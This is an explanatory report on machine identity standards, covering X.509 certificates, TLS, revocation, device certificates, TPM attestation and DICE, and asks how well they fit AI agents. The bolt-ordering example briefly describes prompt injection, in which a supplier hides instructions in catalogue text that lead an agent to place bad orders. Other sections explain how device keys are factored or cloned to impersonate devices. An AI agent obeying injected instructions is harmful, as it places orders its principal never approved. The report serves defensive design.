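# Cryptographic identity standards for machines and their fit for AI agents

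## How does a machine prove its identity, and what is there to identify in an AI agent?

Machine identity is the branch of computer security that covers how devices, servers and programs prove to one another who they are. A machine usually presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a name to a public key, and then proves that it holds the matching private key. The dominant certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988. Web browsers check an X.509 certificate when they open a secure site, and many companies use the same format so that their own servers can recognise each other.

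AI agents now need something similar. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls an AI model (a trained network that produces text or other output) and acts on the result through tools until a task is done. Agents sign in to services, place orders and hand work to other agents, often with nobody watching each step. Few have an identity of their own. According to industry figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% have them use shared API keys, which are secret strings that work much like passwords.

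Specialists disagree about how much has to change to identify AI agents. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent like any other running software and combine existing standards to identify it. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, and has no formal standing yet. Otsuka and colleagues accept that the existing credentials for running software are mature, but find that no current standard covers the whole problem and want an infrastructure for agents designed from first principles.

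A manufacturer might use an AI agent to order parts from suppliers. An ordinary program, called the harness, holds the agent's keys, calls the model and runs the tools. The harness runs on a server the manufacturer rents from a cloud provider, while the model runs on another company's machines. When an order for 10,000 bolts arrives, the supplier needs to know whether it came from the manufacturer, and may also want to know more about the agent that sent it.

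### Keys, signatures and hashes

A key pair is two matching values that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The security of the pair depends on no attacker having enough computing power to work out the private key from the public one.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or the contents of a disk. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash therefore serves as a file's fingerprint, and anyone who kept it can tell later whether the file has changed.

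A digital signature combines a hash function with a key pair. To sign a message m, the owner of the key pair computes the hash H(m) and then a signature s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced s for exactly that message. If someone on the network changes an order from 10,000 bolts to 100,000, verification fails. The supplier still can't tell from a valid signature who owns the key, because a public key is a string of digits with no name on it.

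### What an X.509 certificate contains

The certificate supplies the name. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, define the form that internet software uses. Its main fields are these:

- **Subject**: the name of whoever holds the key. It can be a structured name with a country and an organisation, and an extension can carry a domain name or email address as well or instead.
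- **Subject public key**: the key itself, with the algorithm it belongs to.
- **Issuer**: the name of the certificate authority (CA), the body that signs the certificate and can later revoke it.
- **Validity**: two dates, notBefore and notAfter.
- **Serial number**: a number that no other certificate from the same CA shares.
- **Extensions**: optional extra fields. One restricts what the key may do, for example signing but not encrypting. Another marks whether the subject may sign certificates for others.

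The certificate format allows any community to define its own extensions, so a CA could use one to add details about an AI agent. But software that does not recognise an extension must reject the whole certificate if the issuer marked the extension as critical, and may ignore the extension if it is non-critical.

The CA hashes all of these fields together and signs the result, so changing any of them breaks the signature. Certificates can therefore travel over untrusted networks and sit on public servers. How far the supplier should believe the name, however, depends on the checks the CA made. The CA may challenge the applicant to prove that it holds the private key, but Cooper and colleagues also allow the CA to take the applicant's word for it.

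To check the CA's signature, the supplier needs the CA's public key, which may come in another certificate signed by a higher CA. The chain ends at a root CA, which signs its own certificate. A self-signed certificate proves only that its issuer holds the private key matching the public key in it, so trust in a root has to come from outside the chain, through somebody's decision to install it. Browser makers ship a list of roots with their software, and a company can run its own root for internal use. The supplier's software then works along the chain, checking that each signature is valid, that the issuer name on one certificate matches the subject name on the next, and that the current date falls within every certificate's validity period.

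### Proving possession of the private key

Since certificates are public, presenting one proves nothing by itself. The holder must also show that it has the private key, without revealing it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, does this while the two sides set up a connection. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, gives the current rules. When the purchasing agent connects to the supplier, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

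1. The harness sends a message with a fresh random value. The supplier's server replies with a random value of its own, and the two sides derive shared encryption keys.
2. The server sends its certificate, proves possession of its own private key, and requests a certificate from the harness.
3. The harness sends the agent's certificate.
4. The harness joins together all the messages so far, hashes them, and signs the hash with its private key. In symbols, it signs Hash(M1 ‖ M2 ‖ … ‖ Mn), where the last message Mn contains the certificate. A fixed label marks the signature as a client's, so that nobody can pass off a signature from one setting in another.
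5. The server verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, and must break off the connection if the check fails.

The random values are new each time, so a recording of one exchange can't be reused later. The private key never crosses the network. But a thief who copies the key from the rented server passes the same test as the manufacturer, because the test only shows possession of the key.

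TLS always requires the server to authenticate but makes client authentication optional, which is why an ordinary web shop does not ask its visitors for certificates. A supplier that wants to recognise agents by their certificates has to turn on client authentication. It also has to decide what each name entitles an agent to do, since Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of applications that use TLS.

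### Expiry and revocation

A certificate stops being valid when it expires or when the CA revokes it. A relying party (the party that acts on the certificate, here the supplier) needs only a clock to check expiry, and should refuse the certificate after its notAfter date. According to Cooper and colleagues, typical reasons to revoke a certificate before that date are a change of name, a change in the relationship between subject and CA, such as an employee leaving, and the theft or suspected theft of the private key.

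The older way to announce a revocation is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a dated, signed list of serial numbers that the CA publishes at regular intervals. The relying party fetches a recent list and looks for the certificate's number. If the CA publishes weekly, relying parties may not learn of a stolen key for up to a week.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) shortens that delay by letting the relying party ask about one certificate at a time. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines three signed answers, "good", "revoked" and "unknown". At a minimum, "good" means that no in-date certificate with that serial number is revoked, so a server may return it even for a certificate that no CA ever issued.

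OCSP also costs a lot to run, and each query shows the CA which site a visitor at a given internet address is opening. Let's Encrypt, a CA that serves a large part of the web, turned its service off on 6 August 2025, and *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this privacy risk as the main reason. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month. Let's Encrypt now publishes only revocation lists.

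The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers, voted in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) to cut the maximum lifetime of public web certificates from 398 days to 47. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* lists the steps: 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. Twenty-five CAs voted in favour and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The ballot's reasoning applies well beyond websites. A CA checks the facts in a certificate when issuing it, and the longer the certificate lasts, the more likely those facts are to be out of date. Revocation depends on several parties acting promptly, which they often do not, whereas relying parties enforce expiry dates very consistently.

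A short certificate lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key but does not prevent it. A thief who takes a key on the second day of a 47-day certificate can use it for over six weeks unless the systems that check the certificate learn it has been revoked. The cap also applies only to certificates for servers on the public internet, so the Forum's rules do not stop the manufacturer from running a private CA and giving its purchasing agent a five-year certificate.

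### Three claims a credential might support

A credential is any certificate or signed token that a machine presents to prove its identity. The supplier might hope to learn three things from one:

- **The key claim**: who holds this key.
- **The software claim**: what program, and what model, is running behind it.
- **The behaviour claim**: how the system will act.

A plain X.509 certificate is designed to support the claim that a named party holds a particular key. The certificate authority (CA) vouches that the key belongs to the name, and the TLS handshake shows that the party on the connection has the key. A careless CA or a stolen key can undermine this proof.

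The standard certificate fields don't describe software. The manufacturer could wipe the rented server, install a different program and copy the old key across, and the certificate would still verify. Evidence for the software claim has to come from other mechanisms, mainly attestation, which is a signed report of what a machine has loaded.

Extended Validation (EV) certificates, the strictest identity certificates on the web, do not cover behaviour. Before issuing one, a CA must verify the legal entity behind a site, including its place of business and registration number. But the CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, in force since August 2026, state that EV certificates focus on the subject's identity "and not on the behavior of the Subject". The certificates offer no assurance that the company is trading, obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with. A verified name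 does have some indirect bearing on conduct, because the supplier knows whom to bill or sue, and the Forum counts help for law enforcement among the purposes of EV certificates. That gives the supplier recourse after a bad order but doesn't help it predict one.

Agents are even harder to predict. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

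### The parts of an agent

There are several definitions of an AI agent. Kasselman and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop. A user or another system sends it a request. The harness passes the request to the model along with other context, such as standing instructions, earlier results and descriptions of the available tools. The model's output indicates which tool to use, and the harness runs that tool and adds the result to the model's context. The loop repeats until the model or the harness ends it.

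| Part | What it is | In the purchasing agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, defined by its numerical weights | A general model that several of the firm's customers share | The firm that hosts the model |
| Harness | The ordinary software around the model | A program on a rented server | The manufacturer, on the cloud provider's hardware |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go to the model with each call | Approved suppliers, spending limits | The manufacturer |
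| Tools | Functions the harness runs at the model's request | Catalogue search, ordering, payment | The manufacturer, or the operator of a remote tool |
| Memory | Notes and past results that the harness stores and reuses | Prices, delivery records, suppliers' messages | The manufacturer, though outsiders' text ends up in it |
| Principal | The person or company the agent acts for | The manufacturer | Its managers |

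An agent's configuration consists of its model version, system prompt and tool list at a given moment. Several organisations each hold part of it. A supplier can also influence the agent's behaviour, because the text of its catalogue enters the model's context. A dishonest supplier could hide instructions in that text, an attack known as prompt injection.

The harness holds the private key. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick it into disclosing them. The rule is sound and protects the key from theft, but it does less against misuse, since a misled model can still output a bad order, and the harness will send it over a connection authenticated with the genuine key. In a conventional purchasing program, the code that holds the key also contains the rules for what to buy. In the agent, the key is on one company's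 rented server, while most of the decision comes from another company's model, which the certificate does not mention.

Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity: the model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or company has delegated to it. These do not correspond one to one. Two deployments of the same weights may behave quite differently, and a single configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders 10,000 bolts from a supplier. An X.509 certificate has one subject, so the manufacturer's CA must choose what the subject refers to. If it names the manufacturer, the supplier knows whom to invoice. If it names the process, the supplier can distinguish one running copy from another but still doesn't know which prompt or model produced the order.

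## How are connected devices given an identity that lasts?

Choosing a certificate's subject is easier for a connected device than for an AI agent, because the device is a physical object with a serial number. A network switch, for example, which links the machines in an office, runs for ten or fifteen years and may belong to an owner its maker has never dealt with. The switch has to prove that it is a genuine product of its maker and, separately, that it belongs on its owner's network. The main standards give it a different certificate for each purpose.

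### The certificate the maker installs

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which develops the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, first published its device identity standard, 802.1AR, in 2009. The current edition is IEEE (2018). A maintenance revision reached its first draft in October 2025, according to IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* project page.

Under 802.1AR, the maker installs an initial device identifier (IDevID) before the device ships, and the owner can later add local device identifiers (LDevIDs). Each identifier consists of a private key, an X.509 certificate for the matching public key, and the CA certificates above it. The IDevID certificate should include the device's serial number in its subject field, and the maker's own CA usually signs it. These certificates have no worldwide root, so an owner who buys from five makers has to decide whether to install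 five roots.

The private keys sit in a protected store that IEEE calls the DevID module. Software on the switch can use the module to sign data but cannot read the keys from it. IEEE recommends that the module generate its own keys, though a maker may generate the IDevID key elsewhere and load it, provided it discloses the method. The module does not have to be a separate chip, and IEEE's examples range from one-time programmable memory to an ordinary storage location that only the operating system protects. Two switches can both conform to the standard and differ greatly in how hard it is to steal their keys, so IEEE expects owners to read a maker's published conformance statement before trusting its root.

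IEEE expects a device with an IDevID to operate indefinitely and says such devices "should use" 99991231235959Z as the notAfter value, one second before the year 10000. This is a recommendation, so a maker can choose an earlier date and still conform. The coming 47-day limit on web certificates guards against outdated information, but an IDevID records a switch's manufacturer and serial number, which never change. An early expiry date would also leave a switch with an expired IDevID if it stayed in a warehouse too long.

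Anyone who extracts a device's private key can clone the device, and the certificate has no expiry date that would stop the clone from working. IEEE also does not require manufacturers to publish revocation lists. The main defence it suggests is for the owner's network to record the public key of every device it admits and refuse a second device that presents the same key.

### Joining the owner's network

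When the owner plugs the switch in, the network can use the IDevID to check that the switch is genuine. The switch has no such way to check the network, which might belong to a thief or to a neighbouring office. Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, fill that gap with an online service, run by the maker, that vouches for the network to the switch. In outline, it works like this:

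1. The switch starts up without settings and finds a neighbouring device that is already on the network. The neighbour relays its messages to the registrar, the owner's server for admitting new devices.
2. The switch and the registrar open a TLS connection. The switch presents its IDevID certificate and proves possession of the key. It can't yet judge the registrar's certificate, so it accepts it provisionally.
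3. The switch signs a request that contains its serial number, a fresh random value and the certificate the registrar has just presented.
4. The registrar checks the IDevID against the maker's root and against the owner's list of expected devices. It then adds its own signature and forwards the request to the maker's service.
5. The service logs the request and returns a voucher, a signed statement that names the switch's serial number and the owner's root certificate.
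6. The switch checks the maker's signature on the voucher with a key it has held since the factory. It then checks that the registrar's certificate leads back to the root in the voucher, and from then on trusts the connection.
7. Over the same connection, the switch asks the owner's CA for an LDevID certificate.

The last step builds on an older enrolment protocol that required a person to approve the owner's root certificate through a separate channel. According to an earlier draft of the IETF's *BRSKI* (2020), the voucher automates that approval.

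A voucher doesn't necessarily prove ownership, because a maker that sells through resellers often doesn't know who bought a given switch. Its service may log the claim and issue the voucher without checking, leaving the registrar to search the log for earlier claims by strangers. Each new owner also needs a new voucher from the maker. Pritikin and colleagues allow makers to issue vouchers ahead of time for offline use, but if a maker goes out of business without doing so, later owners have to configure the switch by hand, assuming the switch permits it.

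The owner decides what the LDevID certificate contains. IEEE describes a CA that combines the IDevID with details from the device's operator and the maker's shipping records, which show that this serial number went to this customer. The certificate can then record what the switch may do on the network. Cheap devices that can't generate keys may reuse the IDevID key for the LDevID. This saves hardware, but if the key is stolen, both identities are compromised.

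### Matter's certificates for the home

Few households have a registrar or anybody to run one. Matter, a smart-home standard from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, gives the registrar's job to a phone app or hub known as the commissioner. The *Matter 1.0 Core Specification* (2022) sets out the rules. Matter has since reached version 1.6, and the Alliance's current handbook describes essentially the same checks.

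A Matter door lock leaves the factory with its own device attestation certificate and private key. The Product Attestation Intermediate, a CA for a single vendor, signs the lock's certificate. A root CA, the Product Attestation Authority, signs the intermediate's certificate. Commissioners keep a list of approved roots, which they can take from a shared database called the Distributed Compliance Ledger. The vendor chooses how long the lock's certificate lasts and may use the same year-9999 expiry date as IEEE.

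The lock also carries a certification declaration, which the Alliance signs after a product passes its tests. Every lock of that model holds the same declaration. It names the vendor, the products and the type of device, and certifies compliance with the Matter protocol. It has a field for a security level, but the Alliance reserves that field for future use, sets it to zero and tells commissioners to ignore it.

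To add the lock to a home, the commissioner sends it a random value. The lock signs that value together with the declaration and a challenge tied to the current connection. The commissioner checks this signature, the certificate chain and the Alliance's signature on the declaration, and confirms that the vendor and product numbers match. The lock then generates a new key pair and signs a certificate request with its factory key. The commissioner obtains an operational certificate from the home network's own CA, and the lock uses it for everyday traffic. A factory reset must erase the operational certificate, but the attestation certificate stays in place for the next buyer.

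| Credential | Issuer | Lifetime | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The maker | Usually to the year 9999 | The maker gave this key to the device with this serial number |
| LDevID | The owner's CA | The owner's choice | The owner admitted this device |
| Matter attestation certificate | The vendor's intermediate CA | The vendor's choice, often without a real end | This is a genuine unit of the vendor's product |
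| Matter certification declaration | The Alliance | One per certified product | The product passed the Alliance's tests |
| Matter operational certificate | The home network's CA | Until renewal or factory reset | This device belongs to this home network |

None of these credentials shows which firmware the device is running, so they all still verify after an attacker replaces it. Matter lets a lock include hashes of its firmware, recorded at boot, in the information it signs when it joins. But the hashes are optional, only devices with a separate secure component may include them, and a commissioner may skip checking them. Regularly reporting the software in use requires further mechanisms, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a machine loads.

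### Devices with weak or shared keys

All of these schemes require each device to have a private key that nobody else has or can guess. Cheap hardware has often failed to meet this requirement. The best-known failure involves RSA, an algorithm whose public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

A device needs random numbers to pick its primes, and one that has only just booted has hardly any sources of randomness. Durumeric (2012) showed what follows. Two routers start from the same internal state and choose the same p. Then some small event, such as the arrival of a network packet, adds a little randomness, and they choose different values of q. Their public numbers are

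N₁ = p × q₁ and N₂ = p × q₂.

If two numbers are each the product of two primes and have only the prime p in common, a computer can find p almost instantly by computing their greatest common divisor, even though factoring either number on its own may be hopeless. For example, the greatest common divisor of 187 and 253 is 11, so 187 = 11 × 17 and 253 = 11 × 23.

Heninger and colleagues looked for such pairs across the internet in 2012. According to *When RSA Fails* (2025), they collected about 6 million TLS certificates and 6 million keys for SSH, a remote login protocol, and found more than 64,000 TLS hosts whose keys they could factor. Most were embedded devices such as routers and firewalls. Despite the publicity, Hastings and colleagues found more vulnerable devices when they repeated the search in 2016, according to *Anomalous keys in Tor relays* (2017). Many makers and owners had never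 patched them.

In *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* (2019), Kilgallin and Vasko examined 75 million RSA certificates from the internet and found that 1 in 172 shared a factor with another. In a sample of 100 million certificates from the public logs where web CAs record what they issue, only 5 did. Both researchers worked for Keyfactor, which sells certificate management, but the gap is hard to dismiss, and they attributed it overwhelmingly to connected devices. Keyfactor cracked some 250,000 certificates for about $3,000, according to Dark Reading's *Weak Crypto Practice Undermining IoT Device Security*.

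Internet scans mainly catch the certificates that devices present on their own web pages, so they reveal little about factory identities. Chi, Enright and McGrew, who worked at Cisco, used the company's own records instead in *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* (2023). They tested the RSA keys in about 226 million device certificates, covering 12 years of products, for shared factors and for identical keys on different devices. Millions of devices had one fault or the other. Most were cheaper models past their support date, but five product lines were still on sale or had only recently gone out of support.

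One of the five was an office telephone, and the attack on it needs no advanced mathematics. The attacker buys a phone of the same model that happens to have the same private key as the chief executive's phone, and extracts the key. The executive's certificate is public, so the attacker can copy it from the network and use it with the extracted key to make and receive calls as the executive. Both the certificate and the proof of possession pass the checks on the company's phone server.

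Chi and colleagues traced the faults to poor randomness at first boot and to mistakes in how separate manufacturing steps were combined. Testing one phone would not have exposed the faults, because a device gathers randomness as it runs, so the researchers had to compare the first keys of many devices. Higher-end products with an approved hardware source of randomness had none of these weaknesses.

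Hardware does not fully solve the problem, though. In 2017 researchers found that a chip maker's software produced RSA primes with a recognisable structure. *ROCA*, a page by the Czech university laboratory CRoCS, estimates that breaking such a 2048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and half that on average. An attacker with 1,000 cores would need about 18 days on average. Some makers have also put the same private key in the firmware of every unit they sold, as Böck describes in *Broken cryptographic keys in embedded devices*.

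More recent results are better, at least for phones. *DROIDCCT* (2026), the latest large survey, tested 505 million RSA keys and 526.2 million elliptic-curve keys from Android devices and found 94 weak RSA keys, mostly from one chip with outdated firmware, and no weak elliptic-curve keys. A phone has far more computing power and sources of randomness than a doorbell, so this result doesn't show that cheaper hardware generates strong keys. Scans of industrial equipment in *Missed Opportunities* (2022) found weak certificate parameters, such as short keys or obsolete hash functions, in 5.2% of deployments that did not rely on public CAs. Operators had generated some of those certificates as recently as 2021.

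### When the algorithm ages before the device

Even a random, unique and well-guarded key can fail if somebody finds a flaw in the mathematics behind it. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

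They did not disclose the algorithms, the key sizes at risk or the resources an attack would require, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A switch maker therefore can't tell whether its products are exposed. The 2018 edition of 802.1AR offers only RSA with 2048-bit keys and an elliptic-curve algorithm called ECDSA, and Matter 1.0 offers only ECDSA. Large quantum computers would break both algorithms, regardless of what the AI models have found.

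An attacker who could compute private keys from public ones would no longer need to open a switch to steal its identity, because the switch's certificate contains its public key. The maker's CA key would be far more useful to the attacker, since its holder could create an IDevID for any serial number. IEEE's remedy for a compromised CA is for owners to remove the maker's root from their trusted list, but that also blocks every genuine device from that maker that has yet to enrol.

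Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle military and classified work, to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the requested actions include planning to replace hardware where necessary and giving priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the keys or code, fixed in the hardware, that a device trusts before anything else), because these may be impossible to update after purchase. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial purchases for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older equipment that can't run them faces retirement by 2030.

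Small devices will have difficulty using the new post-quantum signature algorithms because their keys and signatures are large. Stern (2026) presents the NSA's approved list, which gives ML-DSA-87 for general signatures and two hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for firmware. An ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627, so a certificate containing both exceeds 7,200 bytes. Matter 1.0 caps certificates at 600 bytes, and even the smallest version of ML-DSA needs about 3,700 for the key and signature.

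The replacement algorithms may not last as long as the hardware either. On 30 November Anthropic published research on an attack against the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack is far from practical, but the company is now somewhat less confident that the mathematics will hold up in the long run, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. Security specialists therefore advise buyers to choose equipment whose algorithms they can change.

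Factory identities (IDevIDs) are poorly suited to a change of algorithm. IEEE lets a maker install several, one for each set of algorithms, but defines no operation for adding another after the device has shipped. An owner can issue new local identities (LDevIDs) if the device supports the new algorithm, perhaps after an update. This has to happen while the old IDevID is still secure, because the owner relies on it to recognise the device during enrolment. Once attackers can forge the old IDevIDs, the owner can no longer tell a genuine device from an impostor by its certificate, and someone has to inspect it in person.

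### Disposal, and what the scheme takes for granted

An owner who retires the switch can delete its LDevIDs, but IEEE's standard delete operation does not remove the IDevID key. A maker may add an operation that does, which IEEE regards as equivalent to decommissioning the device. Unless the key is removed, the discarded switch keeps an identity that is valid for almost 8,000 years, so owners have to make sure their network no longer accepts its serial number. Owners of Matter devices remove a discarded lock from the access lists of their other devices. In 2025, three years after the first version, the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4.2* added standard revocation lists for compromised factory certificates.

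Device identity works as well as it does because a device is a single physical object, normally with one maker. The maker knows what it built and can sign for it, although Matter's declaration has optional fields for products that one company builds and another sells. Because there is only one object, the certificate's subject stays the same throughout the device's life. The device should also have one private key that never leaves it, and the Cisco phones show what happens when two devices share one.

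The remaining assumption is that the software changes rarely and only with the maker's approval. A well-designed switch installs an update only after checking the maker's signature, so an owner who trusts the maker's certificate has some reason to trust the next version of the firmware, even though the certificate doesn't mention it. Most changes to an AI agent have no comparable signature. The manufacturer in the bolt example can rewrite its purchasing agent's system prompt in an afternoon, and the firm that hosts the model can replace the weights overnight.

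## How does hardware prove which software a device is running?

An attacker who takes over a switch or a server also controls what it reports about itself, so an altered operating system can claim to be the approved version. The evidence has to come from a part of the machine that ordinary software can't rewrite. In PCs and servers, that part is usually the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM began as a separate chip, but Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that manufacturers increasingly build it into the processor. In the bolt example, the manufacturer could use the TPM in its rented server to check that the machine started the approved operating system, and only then give the agent's harness its keys.

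### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of fixed startup code loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, before handing over control, each stage hashes the next one, adds an entry to an ordinary log, and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM.

The TPM has 24 registers, and software can't write a value of its choosing into the ones that record the boot. It can only extend a register, which makes the TPM compute

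new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means "followed by". The boot registers start at zero, and only a restart clears them.

SHA-256 outputs are too long to follow by eye, so the example below uses a toy hash that joins the old value and the measurement into one four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder.

| Stage | Measurement, approved software | Register | Measurement, one byte of the bootloader changed | Register |
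|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | none | 00 | none | 00 |
| Firmware | 42 | 0042 → 42 | 42 | 0042 → 42 |
| Bootloader | 17 | 4217 → 46 | 71 | 4271 → 03 |
| Kernel | 85 | 4685 → 29 | 85 | 0385 → 94 |

The changed byte gives the bootloader a different measurement, so the register ends at 94 instead of 29 even though the kernel is identical. The final value also depends on order, and would be 68 if the kernel came before the bootloader.

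The altered bootloader can't stop the firmware from recording its hash, because that happens before the bootloader starts. It could still send a false measurement for the kernel. With the toy hash, reporting 20 instead of 85 would bring the register back to 29 and conceal the attack. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a false measurement that would restore the expected register value.

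No earlier stage measures the fixed startup code, so the whole record depends on the manufacturer having protected that code. A measured boot also doesn't stop any software from running. Secure Boot, a separate feature of PC firmware, refuses to launch a bootloader without a valid signature from an approved vendor. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an open-source attestation system for servers, describes how an attacker can get around this by installing an old bootloader that has a security hole but still carries a valid signature. Vendors can't easily revoke the signing key, because many machines would then fail to start. A measured boot exposes the swap if somebody compares the bootloader's hash with those of current versions.

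### The signed quote

To check a distant machine, a verifier, the party that appraises the evidence, asks the TPM for a quote:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random value that it uses only once.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the TPM and names the registers to report.
3. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a private key that never leaves it.
4. The server returns this signed quote together with the log.
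5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then runs the log's measurements through the extend formula and confirms that the result matches the signed registers.
6. The verifier compares each measurement with the reference value for an approved version.

The nonce prevents replay, as the random values in TLS do. Without it, an attacker could infect the server and then send a quote saved before the infection. The log doesn't need its own signature because deleting or editing an entry causes a mismatch in step 5.

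The log also reduces the number of reference values a verifier needs. Suppose the manufacturer approves three versions of the firmware, four of the bootloader and ten of the kernel. These can produce 120 final register values, but a verifier that checks the log entry by entry needs only 17 reference values. Thomas and colleagues criticise schemes that reduce the whole system to one opaque value, because owners update components separately and each update changes that value.

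A quote is only as accurate as the measurements that went into it, because the TPM signs the values it received and can't check whether they describe what really ran. Keylime points out that the verifier therefore has to trust the firmware that writes the first entries, and that it trusts the bootloader's entries only because the firmware's measurement shows an approved bootloader.

### How the verifier knows the TPM is real

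A short program could imitate a TPM and sign any register values an attacker wanted. To rule that out, each genuine TPM holds an endorsement key, and the TPM's maker signs a certificate for it. The TPM signs quotes with a different key, the attestation key, so the verifier needs proof that both keys are in the same chip. During enrolment, a server encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with that endorsement key can decrypt it, and the TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the attestation key. A machine that returns the right secret therefore proves that its TPM holds both keys.

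A TPM's endorsement certificate proves that the chip is genuine but doesn't identify the machine it is in. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, deliberately leaves details of the machine out of the certificate. An infected server could therefore enrol the TPM of a healthy one and forward its quotes. By default, Keylime leaves the owner to check that a TPM belongs to the server enrolling it, either by verifying the endorsement key by hand or by keeping an inventory that matches keys to machines. If the server has an IDevID, a factory certificate that contains the server's serial number, the owner can tie the attestation key to that certificate instead.

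The manufacturer in the bolt example has less evidence of what software is running, because a rented server is often a virtual machine. A virtual machine's TPM is usually a program that the cloud provider runs, and most such virtual TPMs no longer trace back to a hardware chip. No certification programme exists for them. According to Keylime's documentation, the customer has to trust the provider's entire infrastructure. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which isolate a program or virtual machine from the owner of the hardware, can reduce the customer's dependence on the provider.

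### DICE for small devices

A door lock or a sensor often has no TPM. For such devices the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a simpler scheme, known as DICE. Instead of keeping a record of the software, a DICE chip mixes the software's hash into the device's keys. At every reset it does the following:

1. A small built-in routine reads the unique device secret (UDS), a random value that nothing else on the chip can read.
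2. The routine hashes the first code that the chip will run after it.
3. It combines the two into a compound device identifier (CDI), which is also a secret.
4. It erases its working copies and blocks access to the UDS until the next reset.
5. It passes the CDI to the first code and starts that code.

The specification gives two formulas for step 3:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(first code))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))

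HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Both formulas make it infeasible to recover the UDS from the CDI, and HMAC protects the UDS better. If malware replaces the first code, the code's hash changes, so the chip computes a different CDI and the malware never receives the old one. The malware still runs, but it can't sign anything with the approved firmware's key.

Most devices run several layers of software. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* extends the scheme through all of them by having each layer repeat the calculation for the next, with its own CDI in place of the UDS:

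CDI of next layer = KDF(CDI of this layer, H(code ‖ configuration ‖ authority ‖ mode ‖ hidden))

A key derivation function (KDF) turns one secret into another. "Authority" identifies whoever may sign approved firmware, "mode" separates normal operation from debugging, and "hidden" is an optional extra input that never appears in a certificate. Each layer must destroy or lock its own CDI before the next layer starts, so a compromised application can't recover the bootloader's secret.

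Each CDI also yields a key pair. Each layer's key signs an X.509 certificate for the next layer's key, and the certificate records the measurements. The key pair at the bottom of the chain comes from the UDS alone, and an outside CA certifies it when the maker builds the device. A verifier who follows the chain upwards learns which device it is and what each layer loaded.

Google's profile also defines a separate secret for encrypting stored data, called the sealing CDI. A firmware update affects these keys differently:

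| Key or secret | What it depends on | After a firmware update |
|---|---|---|
| Device key pair | The UDS only | Stays the same |
| Attestation CDI and its key pair | The UDS and all the inputs above, including the code | Changes, and the device issues a new certificate for it |
| Sealing CDI | The UDS, authority, mode and hidden input | Stays the same, so the device can still read its own data |

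A verifier can therefore recognise the same lock before and after an update and see that its software has changed. The sealing CDI doesn't depend on the code, so Google advises using it only on devices that check firmware signatures at startup. Otherwise, unauthorised firmware might be able to read the sealed data.

Other DICE designs derive the device's long-term key from the first layer's CDI rather than directly from the UDS. The maker then has to keep that layer small and avoid changing it, because a patch gives the device a new identity. The Trusted Computing Group lets the maker decide how often to accept a new identity and how to link it to the old one.

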